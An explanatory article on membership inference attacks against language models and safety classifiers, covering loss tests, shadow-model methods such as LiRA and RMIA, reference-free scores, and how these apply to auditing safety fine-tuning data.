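# Membership inference and memorisation of safety training data in language models

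## Safety training data and the question of membership

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, in a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on much smaller sets of examples made for specific purposes. Its safety training data consists of the examples in these sets that teach it to avoid harm, for instance by declining to help with a burglary or by directing someone in distress to a helpline.

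Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular example was in its training data. Examples in the training data are called members, other examples are non-members, and the model being tested is the target model. Researchers developed the technique mainly to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its data. The technique is also of interest for safety data, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may have learned something general about harm, or it may only be repeating an answer from its training. A method for detecting training examples looks, at first sight, like a way to tell which.

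### What the data looks like and how a model trains on it

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, in many small steps, so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of *n* tokens the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token adds about 0.1 to a text's loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1. Low loss therefore means that the model assigned the text a high probability. Training on a text tends to lower its loss, and most membership tests are based on this effect.

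Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. A safety example might pair the prompt "How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi without asking?" with an answer that declines and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. For its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA took unsafe prompts from four public datasets, two of them chosen to cover jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's safeguards), and added safe prompts for balance. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that drew out suitable refusals, with separate templates for self-harm that encourage the use of helplines, and filtered the answers with a classifier. The full fine-tuning mixture contained more than 18 million samples, and the model could train on the smaller datasets in it many times. Stock wording and repetition both matter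 for what a model might memorise, as discussed later.

Fine-tuning usually counts the loss on the answer alone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this standard practice, called prompt masking: the model reads the prompt, but the prompt's tokens are left out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users ask. In longer conversations, developers count either every assistant turn or only the last. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) argues for counting the prompt as well, except for the fixed formatting tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and answer separate weights, of which the usual practice (zero for the prompt, one for the answer) is a special case. Masking complicates membership inference because the distinctive part of a safety example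 is the harmful request, which training never directly made more likely, while the answer that training did make more likely is often a refusal much like thousands of others.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons. A preference pair holds one prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the prompt "Write a message that makes my flatmate feel stupid", the chosen answer might offer a frank note about the washing-up, and the rejected one might supply the insult. In the classic method a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. Its loss on a pair is

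$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores counts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, does without the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

Safety pairs can discourage both unsafe answers and over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. For harmful prompts, the *Nemotron* developers marked a safe answer as chosen and an unsafe one as rejected. For safe prompts, they marked an over-refusal as rejected. Sometimes the model under training writes both answers. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model answered each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yielded a pair if the answers included both a natural refusal and an unsafe reply. The same study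 added short harmless requests to its fine-tuning data because almost all the short requests already there were paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests for being short.

Reinforcement learning needs only a prompt and a way to score answers. The model writes its own answers, a rule or a reward model rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. The prompt might be "How can I read my partner's messages without them noticing?", with a reward of 1 for an answer that gives no such help and 0 for one that does. *ReSI* (2026), a method of repeated safety training, uses this type of rule. An answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 or 0 according to a safety score, and an answer to a harmless prompt must also comply in full to earn 1. The training set contains no reference answers, so the prompt is the only fixed text the model could have memorised.

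These later stages use much less data than pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts for OLMo 2, whose developers publish all its data: 939,000 samples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference optimisation and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. These counts include mathematics and general instructions as well as safety.

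The remaining kind of safety data is labelled text for training classifiers. A safety classifier reads a user's message or a whole conversation and labels it. One training example might be the message "I haven't slept since the funeral and I can't face work", with the label "may need support". *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that read single prompts, others that read long dialogues, and some that follow one user across many conversations to detect lasting distress. A classifier's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label.

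### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a challenger and a tester. The challenger draws a training set from a larger population of examples and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same population that was not in the set. The tester may query the model and draw further examples from the population, and must say whether the example it was given is a member of the training set.

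Members and non-members need to come from the same population, because if they differ in topic or date, a tester can tell them apart without querying the model.

A tester computes a score for each example and classifies the example as a member if its score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, in which case the tester flags examples with unusually low loss. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, even one that wasn't trained on them. Stronger methods, such as the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), correct for this by comparing the target model with other models trained for the purpose.

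Two measures recur throughout the field. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the tester flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester flags by mistake. Lowering the score threshold for flagging tends to raise both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the two rates over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

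Average measures such as accuracy and AUC can hide how well a test identifies members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept another 25,000 as non-members, and ran the simple loss test, which treats low loss as a sign of membership. It was right 60% of the time, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. When they allowed it to flag just 0.1% of non-members, it found no members. The test was good only at recognising non-members. Conversely, a test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, even though it fully exposes those few people. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate.

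### Why a flagged example may still be a non-member

Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged example really is a member. That depends also on *p*, the share of members among the candidates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)\times \text{FPR}}$$

Take a test with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 20% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, and give it 10,000 candidates.

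| | Half are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members flagged (20%) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Non-members | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Non-members flagged (5%) | 250 | 495 |
| Flagged examples that are members | 80% | about 4% |

The test is the same in both columns. With few members about, the false alarms swamp the true finds.

The figures are close to real ones. Hughes and colleagues report recovering 19% of the conversations that a classifier had trained on as signs of distress, at a 5% false-positive rate. They describe the 5% as the share of flagged candidates that are false alarms, but it is the share of non-members that are flagged, and the table shows how much the two can differ. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) points out that attack papers, with rare exceptions, test on equal numbers of members and non-members,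 which makes this mistake easy. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that earlier attacks failed once members were scarce, though their own attack could still reach high precision in some such settings.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, ask for 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. To meet that standard, a test that finds 20% of members would need a false-positive rate of about 0.12%, which is about one-fortieth of the 5% in the table.

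### Why people ask

Privacy is the oldest motive for asking whether a text was in a model's training data. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) describes the same practice at six leading US companies. Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* lists being flagged for safety review as a ground for using a conversation, separate from the user's consent, and the uses include training models for the company's Safeguards team. The conversations that people would least like to see exposed are therefore among the most likely to become training data for classifiers.

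Membership inference does not reveal the text of a conversation, because the tester must already have it. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) notes that membership inference is a weaker breach than extraction, in which a model outputs its training data. But membership alone can be sensitive, as in Jebreel and colleagues' example of a dataset drawn from addiction treatment, where being in the data reveals that a person was treated. They nevertheless judge the threat weak under realistic conditions, because attacks are rarely certain enough to rule out an innocent explanation. Their review covers attacks on conventional classifiers, so it applies more directly to safety classifiers than to chatbots.

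Membership inference is also one of the few ways an outside auditor might check what a model was trained on when its developer publishes no data. Where the data is public, auditors can read it, and what they find is sometimes worrying. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined Dolci, the open dataset behind the later stages of OLMo 3, and found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. It also found that DPO training on the data worsened results on safety benchmarks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the rate of unsafe answers rose at the DPO stage in both main versions of OLMo 3.

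A related worry is that a good score on a safety test may reflect recall if the test's questions were also in the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in one public safety test, Aegis-2.0, overlapped with the classifier's training data. Of the test's 1,964 prompts, 176 with substantive content matched word for word, even after a procedure meant to remove such overlaps. Overlap can have a large effect on scores in capability tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in a well-known coding test, complete with their reference solutions. Marking every leaked question as wrong across 20 benchmarks cut the model's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models.

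The last motive is doubt about whether refusals show that a model recognises harm. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the standard chat version of OLMo 3 went from 39.0% unsafe answers before fine-tuning to 3.9% at the end of training. A model could improve this way by recognising harm or by acquiring a habit of refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case of the habit. After fine-tuning on a refusal, a model gave that same refusal, byte for byte, to all 200 harmless instructions it was tested on, none of which were in its training data, so it would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

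## Shadow-model attacks

The simple loss test applies one threshold to easy and hard examples alike. A better test would compare the target's loss on an example with the loss expected if the example was a member and the loss expected if it was not. The target alone can't supply both expected losses, but a tester can estimate them by training more models on data the tester chooses. These shadow models, also called reference models, imitate the target, and the tester knows exactly which examples each of them trained on.

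### Training an attack on known data

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the technique and tried it on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on a customer's data. For each record it receives, such a classifier returns one probability per class and nothing about its inner workings. The attack has four steps:

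1. The tester gathers records resembling the target's training data and trains several shadow models on them, with the same service or algorithm that produced the target. None of these records come from the target's own training set, which is the hardest case for the tester.
2. The tester queries each shadow model with the records it trained on and with an equal number of records it did not train on. The tester labels the first group of outputs "in" and the second "out".
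3. On these labelled outputs the tester trains an attack model, which is itself a classifier. Its input is a record's true class together with the list of probabilities, and its answer is "in" or "out". Each class gets its own attack model, because the probabilities look different from class to class.
4. The tester queries the target with the record in question and passes the result to the attack model.

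The attack relies on similar models behaving alike when they are trained in the same way on similar data. If the shadow models are more confident on members than on other records, the target probably is too.

The tester also needs suitable records, and Shokri and colleagues tried three sources. The first was the target model itself. They started from a random record, changed a few features at a time, and kept the changes that raised the target's confidence in a chosen class. This works for shopping histories made of yes-or-no entries, but may fail for detailed images, where there are too many possible inputs to search. The second source was population statistics, which they used to draw each feature separately at its known frequency. The third was real records with 10% or 20% of the entries flipped.

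The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model trained on 10,000 shopping records and 74% against Amazon's. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. The attack still reached 90% against Google's model when all the shadow data was synthetic. For half of the medical procedures predicted by a model trained on Texas hospital stays, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged as members were members.

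Many of these targets were badly overfitted, meaning they did far better on their training examples than on new ones. The attack's median precision was 97% on an image classifier that labelled only 20% of new pictures correctly, and 71% on another that labelled 60% correctly. It flagged nearly every member in both cases, so 71% precision on a balanced test means it also flagged about 40% of the non-members.

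The attack model also pools all the examples in a class and learns what a typical member looks like, so it can misclassify a non-member as a member if the example is easy for any model.

### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA replaces the pooled comparison with a separate one for each example. Carlini and colleagues start from two hypotheses, that the target's training data contained the example or that it did not. Suppose someone trained the model many times on random datasets, half of which included the example. The example's loss would vary between runs and form two distributions, IN for the runs with the example and OUT for the runs without it. The attack tests which distribution better explains the target's loss.

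In practice the tester takes a pool of examples twice the size of one training set and trains each shadow model on a random half of it. Every example then falls into the training sets of about half the models, so a single batch of models serves for the whole pool. For each example the tester collects the losses from the models that had it and from those that did not, and fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to each group. A Gaussian needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so four numbers describe each example. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target's loss ℓ:

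$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\ell \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any permitted false-positive rate, no test finds more members than one that sets a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. This guarantee holds for the true distributions over whole models, which nobody can write down. LiRA reduces the model to a single loss and assumes that losses follow a Gaussian, and each step can lose some power. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the test may fall short of the best possible one where losses are not Gaussian.

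As an illustration, suppose that shadow models trained without a certain safety example have a mean loss of 2.4 on it, that those trained with it have a mean of 2.2, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. The target's loss is 2.25. When the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\Lambda = \frac{(\ell-\mu_{\text{out}})^2-(\ell-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{0.0225-0.0025}{0.02} = 1$$

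The ratio itself is then about 2.7, so the odds that the example is a member rise by that factor. The probability of membership rises from 50% to 73% if half of all candidates are members, and from 1% to about 2.7% if one in a hundred is.

A stock refusal that any chat model predicts easily might have a mean loss of 0.40 without training on it and 0.38 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a loss of 0.38 on the target model. A plain loss test would rank this refusal far above the first example, because 0.38 is much lower than 2.25. LiRA gives it a ratio of only 1.08, since models that never trained on it have almost the same loss. The first example's loss is high, but it would be unusually low for a model that never trained on that example.

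Examples differ in how hard they are to predict and in how much their loss changes when they are in the training set. The average change is closely related to counterfactual memorisation, which a later section defines. Carlini and colleagues found both kinds of variation when they trained 1,024 models on random subsets of an image collection. By adjusting for both, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reproduced the original set-up on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 10.3% of the members, while a single loss threshold found 0.1%, the same as chance.

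The drawback is that shadow models take a long time to train. Jebreel and Sánchez trained one of these small image classifiers in about seven minutes, but the 256 shadow models took 29 hours. The shadow models also can't provide an IN distribution for an example that turns up after they are trained, because none of them was trained on it. An offline version of LiRA uses only the OUT models and measures how unusual the target's loss would be for a non-member. In the same test, it found 3.3% of members, compared with 10.3% for the version that uses both IN and OUT models.

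### Working with fewer models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for testers who can afford only a few reference models. It begins by dividing the probability that the target gives to an example by the average probability that the reference models give to it:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{\text{average of } p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Dividing by the average reference probability corrects for easy examples, since the reference models also give them high probabilities. To judge whether a text's ratio α(x) is large enough to count as evidence, the tester computes the same ratio for many other texts *z* from the same population. The RMIA score is the share of those texts for which α(x) is at least γ times α(z), where the tester chooses γ. Suppose γ is 1 and the target gives a text 1.5 times its average reference probability. If 97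 out of 100 other texts have a ratio of 1.5 or less, the score is 0.97.

LiRA has to estimate the spread of two distributions for every example, and a handful of models gives a poor estimate. RMIA can work with one or two reference models because it needs only one average per example and compares each example with others from the population. For that comparison, the tester has to query models on the population examples but doesn't have to train more models.

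Researchers disagree about whether LiRA or RMIA is the stronger attack. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) calls RMIA the state of the art. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a small language model with 128 reference models. The AUCs were similar, but LiRA found more members at low false-positive rates. When Hayes and colleagues allowed only reference models that had not trained on the example, about 64 per example, RMIA did better on both measures. The choice therefore depends mostly on how many reference models the budget allows. LiRA is preferable with a hundred or more, some of them trained on the example, and RMIA with only a few.

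### Results on language models

Until recently nobody had run attacks of this strength on language models at a realistic scale, because training even one reference model from scratch was too expensive. Researchers either used attacks without reference models, which often did no better than guessing, or ran strong attacks on very small models. It was unclear whether the results were poor because the attacks were weak or because there was no signal to detect.

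Hayes and colleagues addressed this by training more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The largest experiment used more than 50 million texts, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

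They first measured how many reference models LiRA needs. For a model with 140 million parameters, going from 2 reference models to 16 raised the AUC by 13%, and going from 16 to 128 raised it by a further 8%. Going from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%. They used 128 for most experiments, so that each text was in the training data of about 64 models and not in that of the rest.

The main test imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and made a single pass through its data (one epoch).

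| Parameters (millions) | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. If every text had the same gap between its IN and OUT means, an AUC of 0.7 would correspond to a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, compared with two in the worked example. A loss typical of members would then raise the odds of membership by only about a third. A tester without reference models should not expect to do better under these conditions, so weak attacks do not fully explain the weak results of earlier studies.

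LiRA is much more effective when a model trains on the same data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one epoch on a full dataset, and LiRA reached an AUC of 0.620. They then trained the same kind of model for two epochs on half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first epoch and 0.744 after the second. With a 140-million-parameter model and only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen.

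In the two-epoch experiment, LiRA had a higher AUC after the second pass than after the first, but it found no more members at very low false-positive rates, where identifications are most confident. The improvement came at moderate false-positive rates, where a tester would also wrongly flag many non-members.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. For 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and fell below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets. When models of different sizes trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were easier to attack. This pattern does not appear in the table, where the amount of data grew along with the model.

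Members used near the end of training were easier to detect than those used early, presumably because later updates had partly overwritten the early ones. Long texts and texts with unusual words were also easier to detect.

A high membership score did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.7%. For most of the texts, members and non-members alike, it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less, and the researchers found no correlation between membership scores and extraction. Training can lower a text's loss slightly but detectably while its exact wording remains very improbable.

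### Well-regularised models and scarce members

Jebreel and Sánchez studied how LiRA performs when developers train their models well and testers lack privileged information. They used image and shopping-record classifiers, with 256 shadow models for each set-up.

Jebreel and Sánchez first changed the training. The CIFAR-10 model in the original set-up was accurate on new pictures, but its average loss on them was 71 times its loss on the training pictures. To reduce this gap, they used regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, for example by varying the pictures at random or switching off parts of the network during training. In a further version, they started from a model already trained on a large general image collection.

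Jebreel and Sánchez's second change was to set the threshold using only the shadow models. Many evaluations choose it by looking at the target's scores on examples whose membership is already known, which an outside tester could not do. Finally, they calculated precision for cases where one candidate in ten, or one in a hundred, is a member. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last three rows use a very strict threshold, meant to let through one non-member in 100,000.

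| | Original training | With regularisation | Regularised and pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pictures | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| Loss on new pictures ÷ loss on training pictures | 71 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| AUC of LiRA | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Members found | 4.0% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| Precision, one in ten a member | 99.5% | 90.9% | 70.8% |
| Precision, one in a hundred a member | 94.7% | 66.5% | 49.1% |

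Better training made the classifier more accurate and the attack much weaker. The precision figures are averages over many target models, and results for individual targets varied widely. With regularisation, the one-in-a-hundred figure had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, because a threshold that worked on the shadow models could label far too many non-members as members on a particular target.

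The standard mentioned earlier was 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. LiRA meets it on the original model but not on the regularised or pretrained models. A variant that uses one standard deviation for all examples reaches 96.7% precision on the regularised model, but it finds only 0.6% of the members. It also fails to meet the standard on the pretrained model.

Across 41 set-ups, the ratio of test loss to training loss correlated closely with LiRA's success, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. Computing the ratio requires no shadow models, so it is a quick first check. It needs to be considered alongside accuracy, because a model that has learned very little also has a low ratio. Jebreel and Sánchez did not test generative models, so the figure of 2 may not apply to text.

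### Unstable decisions about single examples

An AUC measures a test's performance over many examples. It cannot establish on its own that one particular example was in the training data, because the result for that example may depend on chance details of training, such as the order of the examples.

Hayes and colleagues tested how the random seed affects membership inference by training 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same 500,000 or so texts. The models differed only in their seed, which determines the order of the data. All 127 were attacked with one fixed set of reference models. Overall performance barely changed from target to target (AUC 0.752, standard deviation 0.007), but the decisions about individual texts changed a great deal.

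The flip rate is the probability that the attack gives opposite verdicts on the same text for two of these targets chosen at random. It is 0 if all the verdicts agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The attack flagged each of these texts for between 52 and 75 of the 127 targets, although the text was in the training data of all 127. With a looser cut-off, a flip rate of at least 0.4, 39.8% of members were unstable. Verdicts on non-members were much steadier because the threshold is set so that few non-members come near it.

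A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correctly flagged members were still coin flips, and 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. An equally good training run on the same data would often have reversed these correct verdicts. Training order is probably part of the reason, because text leaves a stronger trace when it comes late in a run, and the same text comes late in one run and early in another.

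Jebreel and Sánchez found similar instability in image classifiers when they repeated the whole procedure, including the shadow models. Twelve runs with identical settings but different seeds flagged 4,833 distinct pictures at the strict threshold, and only 367 of those were flagged in every run. For any two runs, about half of the pictures flagged by either were flagged by both.

LiRA's ranking of the pictures was more stable than its list of those above the threshold. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83, and pictures that dropped out of the top 1% usually stayed close to the cut-off. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that LiRA is better suited to ranking examples by risk than to picking out a small, definite set from a single run. The same caution applies to an auditor who wants to know whether a model learned a particular refusal from a particular training example.

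### What carries over to safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning differs from the pretraining that Hayes and colleagues studied, mostly in ways that help the tester. The datasets are small, and developers often train on them several times, as NVIDIA could with the smaller sets for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. In the experiments on language models, repetition raised the AUC more than any other factor, so the ceiling of 0.7 for one-epoch pretraining may not apply to fine-tuning. Safety examples also come late in training, when they leave stronger traces, although any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning that follows may weaken those traces.

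Results for the pretrained image classifiers suggest the opposite. They too had general training followed by a few epochs on a smaller set, but LiRA was weaker on them than on the original models, though not always close to guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Regularisation may explain much of the difference. Because the pictures were randomly altered, the classifier was rarely trained on exactly the same input twice, whereas a language model that repeats its fine-tuning data is normally trained on the same tokens each time. A safety set's exposure will therefore depend on how closely the model has fitted it. A developer can get a first indication by comparing the loss on the safety examples with the loss on similar examples kept out of training.

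Shadow models for safety fine-tuning also take far less compute to train, because they can all start from the same pretrained model. With a pool of 20,000 safety examples, a developer could fine-tune 128 copies on a random 10,000 each, so that each example would be in the training data of about 64 models and absent from the rest. That is a large but feasible job for the developer of a moderately sized model. An outside auditor would need the model's weights from before fine-tuning, the candidate examples and a good idea of the training recipe, few of which are available for closed models. Even small differences between the shadow models and the target can shift the scores and add false positives.

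Whoever runs the test also needs non-members to measure its false-positive rate. If the released model trained on all 20,000 examples, the pool contains none. The developer would have to set aside a random sample of examples from the same source before training.

If the developer masked the prompt during training, the tester should compare losses on the answer alone. But answers in safety data are often short and conventional, whereas Hayes and colleagues found that long, unusual texts were the most exposed. LiRA is therefore more likely to identify a distinctive answer as training data, such as one that names a particular helpline and responds to the details of a message, than a one-line refusal.

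Safety examples also tend to come in families, such as one jailbreak wrapped around fifty different requests. A shadow model that leaves out one of the fifty still trains on about half of the others and may learn nearly the same answer from them. The IN and OUT distributions then overlap, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. LiRA measures what the single example added to the rest of the data, which may be almost nothing even if the model learned its refusal entirely from that family. To test the family's influence, the tester would have to include or leave out all fifty together.

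Membership decisions about single safety examples may be no more stable than those about web pages or photographs. Because fine-tuning takes little compute, a developer can measure the flip rate by repeating the target's own fine-tuning with several seeds and counting how often the decision on an example changes.

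## Attacks without shadow models and the problem of unfair comparisons

Training shadow models takes computing power and good knowledge of the target's training recipe, and most outside testers have neither. Researchers have therefore designed attacks that use only the target model, or the target and one other existing model. Some of these attacks work very well on fine-tuned models. Others got good results because the members and non-members in their tests differed in date, topic or wording.

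### Scores from the target model alone

An attack that uses only loss can mistake an easy text for a member, and LiRA corrects for this with shadow models. Other attacks use less compute by estimating a text's difficulty from the text itself or from the target model's other predictions.

The zlib score divides a text's loss by the text's length after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict, so a low loss on it is weak evidence of membership. Suppose two texts of equal length both have a loss of 2, but one compresses to 400 bytes and the other to 800. Their scores are 0.005 and 0.0025. The second text looks more like a member, because the model predicts it just as well even though it is less repetitive. A similar score compares a text's loss with the loss on the same text in lower case.

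Min-K% scores a text using only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. With *k* set to 20, it uses the 10 least likely tokens in a 50-token text. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives a very low probability, and that training on a text raises the probability of those words. Most tokens in a refusal are conventional and easy for any chat model to predict. Min-K% would concentrate on the few less predictable ones, such as the name of a drug or a helpline.

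Min-K%++ adds a correction for the position of each token. It takes the token's log-probability, subtracts the mean μ for that position and divides by the standard deviation σ:

$$s_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's predictions at that point. Take a token with a log-probability of −3, or a probability of about 5%. After "My name is", where thousands of names are possible, the mean might be −5 and the standard deviation 1, which gives the token a score of +2. After "Once upon a", where one word is nearly certain, the mean might be −0.5 with the same standard deviation, which gives a score of −2.5. The final score is the average of the lowest *k*% of token scores.

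These corrections help little. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 encyclopedia passages for three epochs and ran several attacks on it. The AUC was 0.725 for plain loss, 0.735 for zlib and 0.688 for Min-K%++. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the three found more than 5.3% of the members.

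### The pretrained model as a reference

A fine-tuned model is easier to attack if the tester also has the pretrained model it came from. The two share an architecture and most of their knowledge, but only the fine-tuned model was trained on the fine-tuning data. Comparing their losses on a text therefore corrects for much of how hard the text is to predict. For many open models, the pretrained version can be downloaded for free.

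The pretrained model is an imperfect substitute for LiRA's OUT models, which train on similar data without the example in question, because it was trained on none of the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on maths lessons gets better at predicting maths lessons in general, including ones that weren't in its training data.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this general improvement in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 synthetic lessons for three epochs. Fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 for members and by 0.331 for other lessons from the same source. About 84% of the improvement on members was therefore unrelated to membership.

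The tokens with the largest improvements were the least useful for distinguishing members from non-members. They were mostly terms that recur throughout the dataset, which the model had learned to predict in any lesson. A few such tokens can outweigh all the others in an average, so Chen and colleagues replaced the average with a vote. Their attack slides a window of a few tokens along the text and adds up each model's loss inside it. A window votes for membership if the fine-tuned model's total is lower than the other model's. The score is the share of windows that vote for membership, averaged over several window sizes.

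For example, suppose that fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.05 on every token of a 100-token member. In a non-member of the same length, it lowered the loss on one technical term by 10 and raised it by 0.05 on each of the other 99 tokens. The average improvement is about 0.05 in both texts, so it can't separate them. With windows of five tokens, all 96 windows in the first text count as votes for membership, but in the second only the five that contain the technical term do.

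Across eleven datasets, the voting attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

Ilić and colleagues dealt with the same problem by using only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's most likely guess is not the actual next token. They reasoned that a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives it. The increase is therefore 19 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.05 as for one with a probability of 0.95. Members receive these increases directly, while non-members benefit only from what the model learns from other texts.

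At each wrongly guessed token, the attack takes the log-probability of the correct token under the fine-tuned model and subtracts the same figure for the pretrained model. It then divides the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls:

$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\text{total rise}}{\text{total fall}}$$

If the log-probability rose by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 at three tokens and fell by 0.3 and 0.1 at two others, the score is 1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4. The attack requires only one pass of the text through each model, with no training.

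The GPT-2 experiment supports this reasoning. Fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of the wrongly guessed positions in members and 52% in non-members. At correctly guessed positions, the figures were 32% and 28%. The attack had an AUC of 0.98 and found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack.

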